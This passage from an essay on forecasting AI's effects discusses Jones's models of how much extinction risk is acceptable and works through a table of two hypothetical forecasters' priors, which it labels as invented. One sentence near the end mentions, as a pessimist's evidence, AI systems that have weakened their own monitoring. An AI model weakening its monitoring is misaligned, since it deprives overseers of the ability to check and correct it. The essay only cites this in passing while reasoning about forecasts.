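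If γ is 2 and consumption is unlimited, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI doesn't extend life, because more is at stake. When AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because the model then counts the longer lives of many future people almost in full.

The historical record can't supply the two most important numbers. No past technology shows how likely AI is to kill everyone, and the last two centuries are a poor guide to whether people could live to 200, since much of the rise in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood. Jones acknowledges that the models leave out spending on safety, which could justify waiting until the risk is lower. The models also treat extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. They assume that everyone consumes the same amount,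 and therefore that the gains reach ordinary people.

### From a prior to a forecast

A forecaster could combine all this by choosing a claim, weighting the reference classes, and then adjusting for what is special about AI. The table shows how two hypothetical forecasters might do this for the claim that AI will leave most people now alive better off over the next thirty years. Their numbers are invented.

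| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies (86% good) | Weight of 80% | Weight of 20% |
| Farming and industry, for people alive at the time | Weight of 15%, 50% good | Weight of 40%, 25% good |
| A more capable agent (no cases, so 50%) | Weight of 5% | Weight of 40% |
| Prior | 79% | 47% |
| Adjustment for AI's features and modern institutions | Doubles the odds | Halves the odds |
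| Chance of a good outcome if there is no existential catastrophe | 88% | 31% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 1% | 10% |
| Final chance of a good outcome | 87% | 28% |

The optimist doubles the odds because modern institutions are better at catching mistakes. The pessimist halves them because AI might do most work and leave little time to correct mistakes. Neither should count the same evidence twice. For example, a pessimist who gives weight to the agent class because AI systems have weakened their own monitoring shouldn't use those incidents again to lower the odds.

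Agreeing about history would close only part of the gap. If the pessimist adopted the optimist's prior of 79% but kept their other judgements, the final figure would be 58%, still 29 points below the optimist's. The rest of the disagreement is about how AI works, who will control it and how well governments will respond.

The forecasters could also disagree about whether to go ahead. In Jones's second model, with 10% growth and γ at 2, the optimist's 1% risk is acceptable but the pessimist's 10% is not. If both also expected AI to halve death rates, even the 10% risk would be acceptable under the model, provided the pessimist believed the gains would reach everyone.
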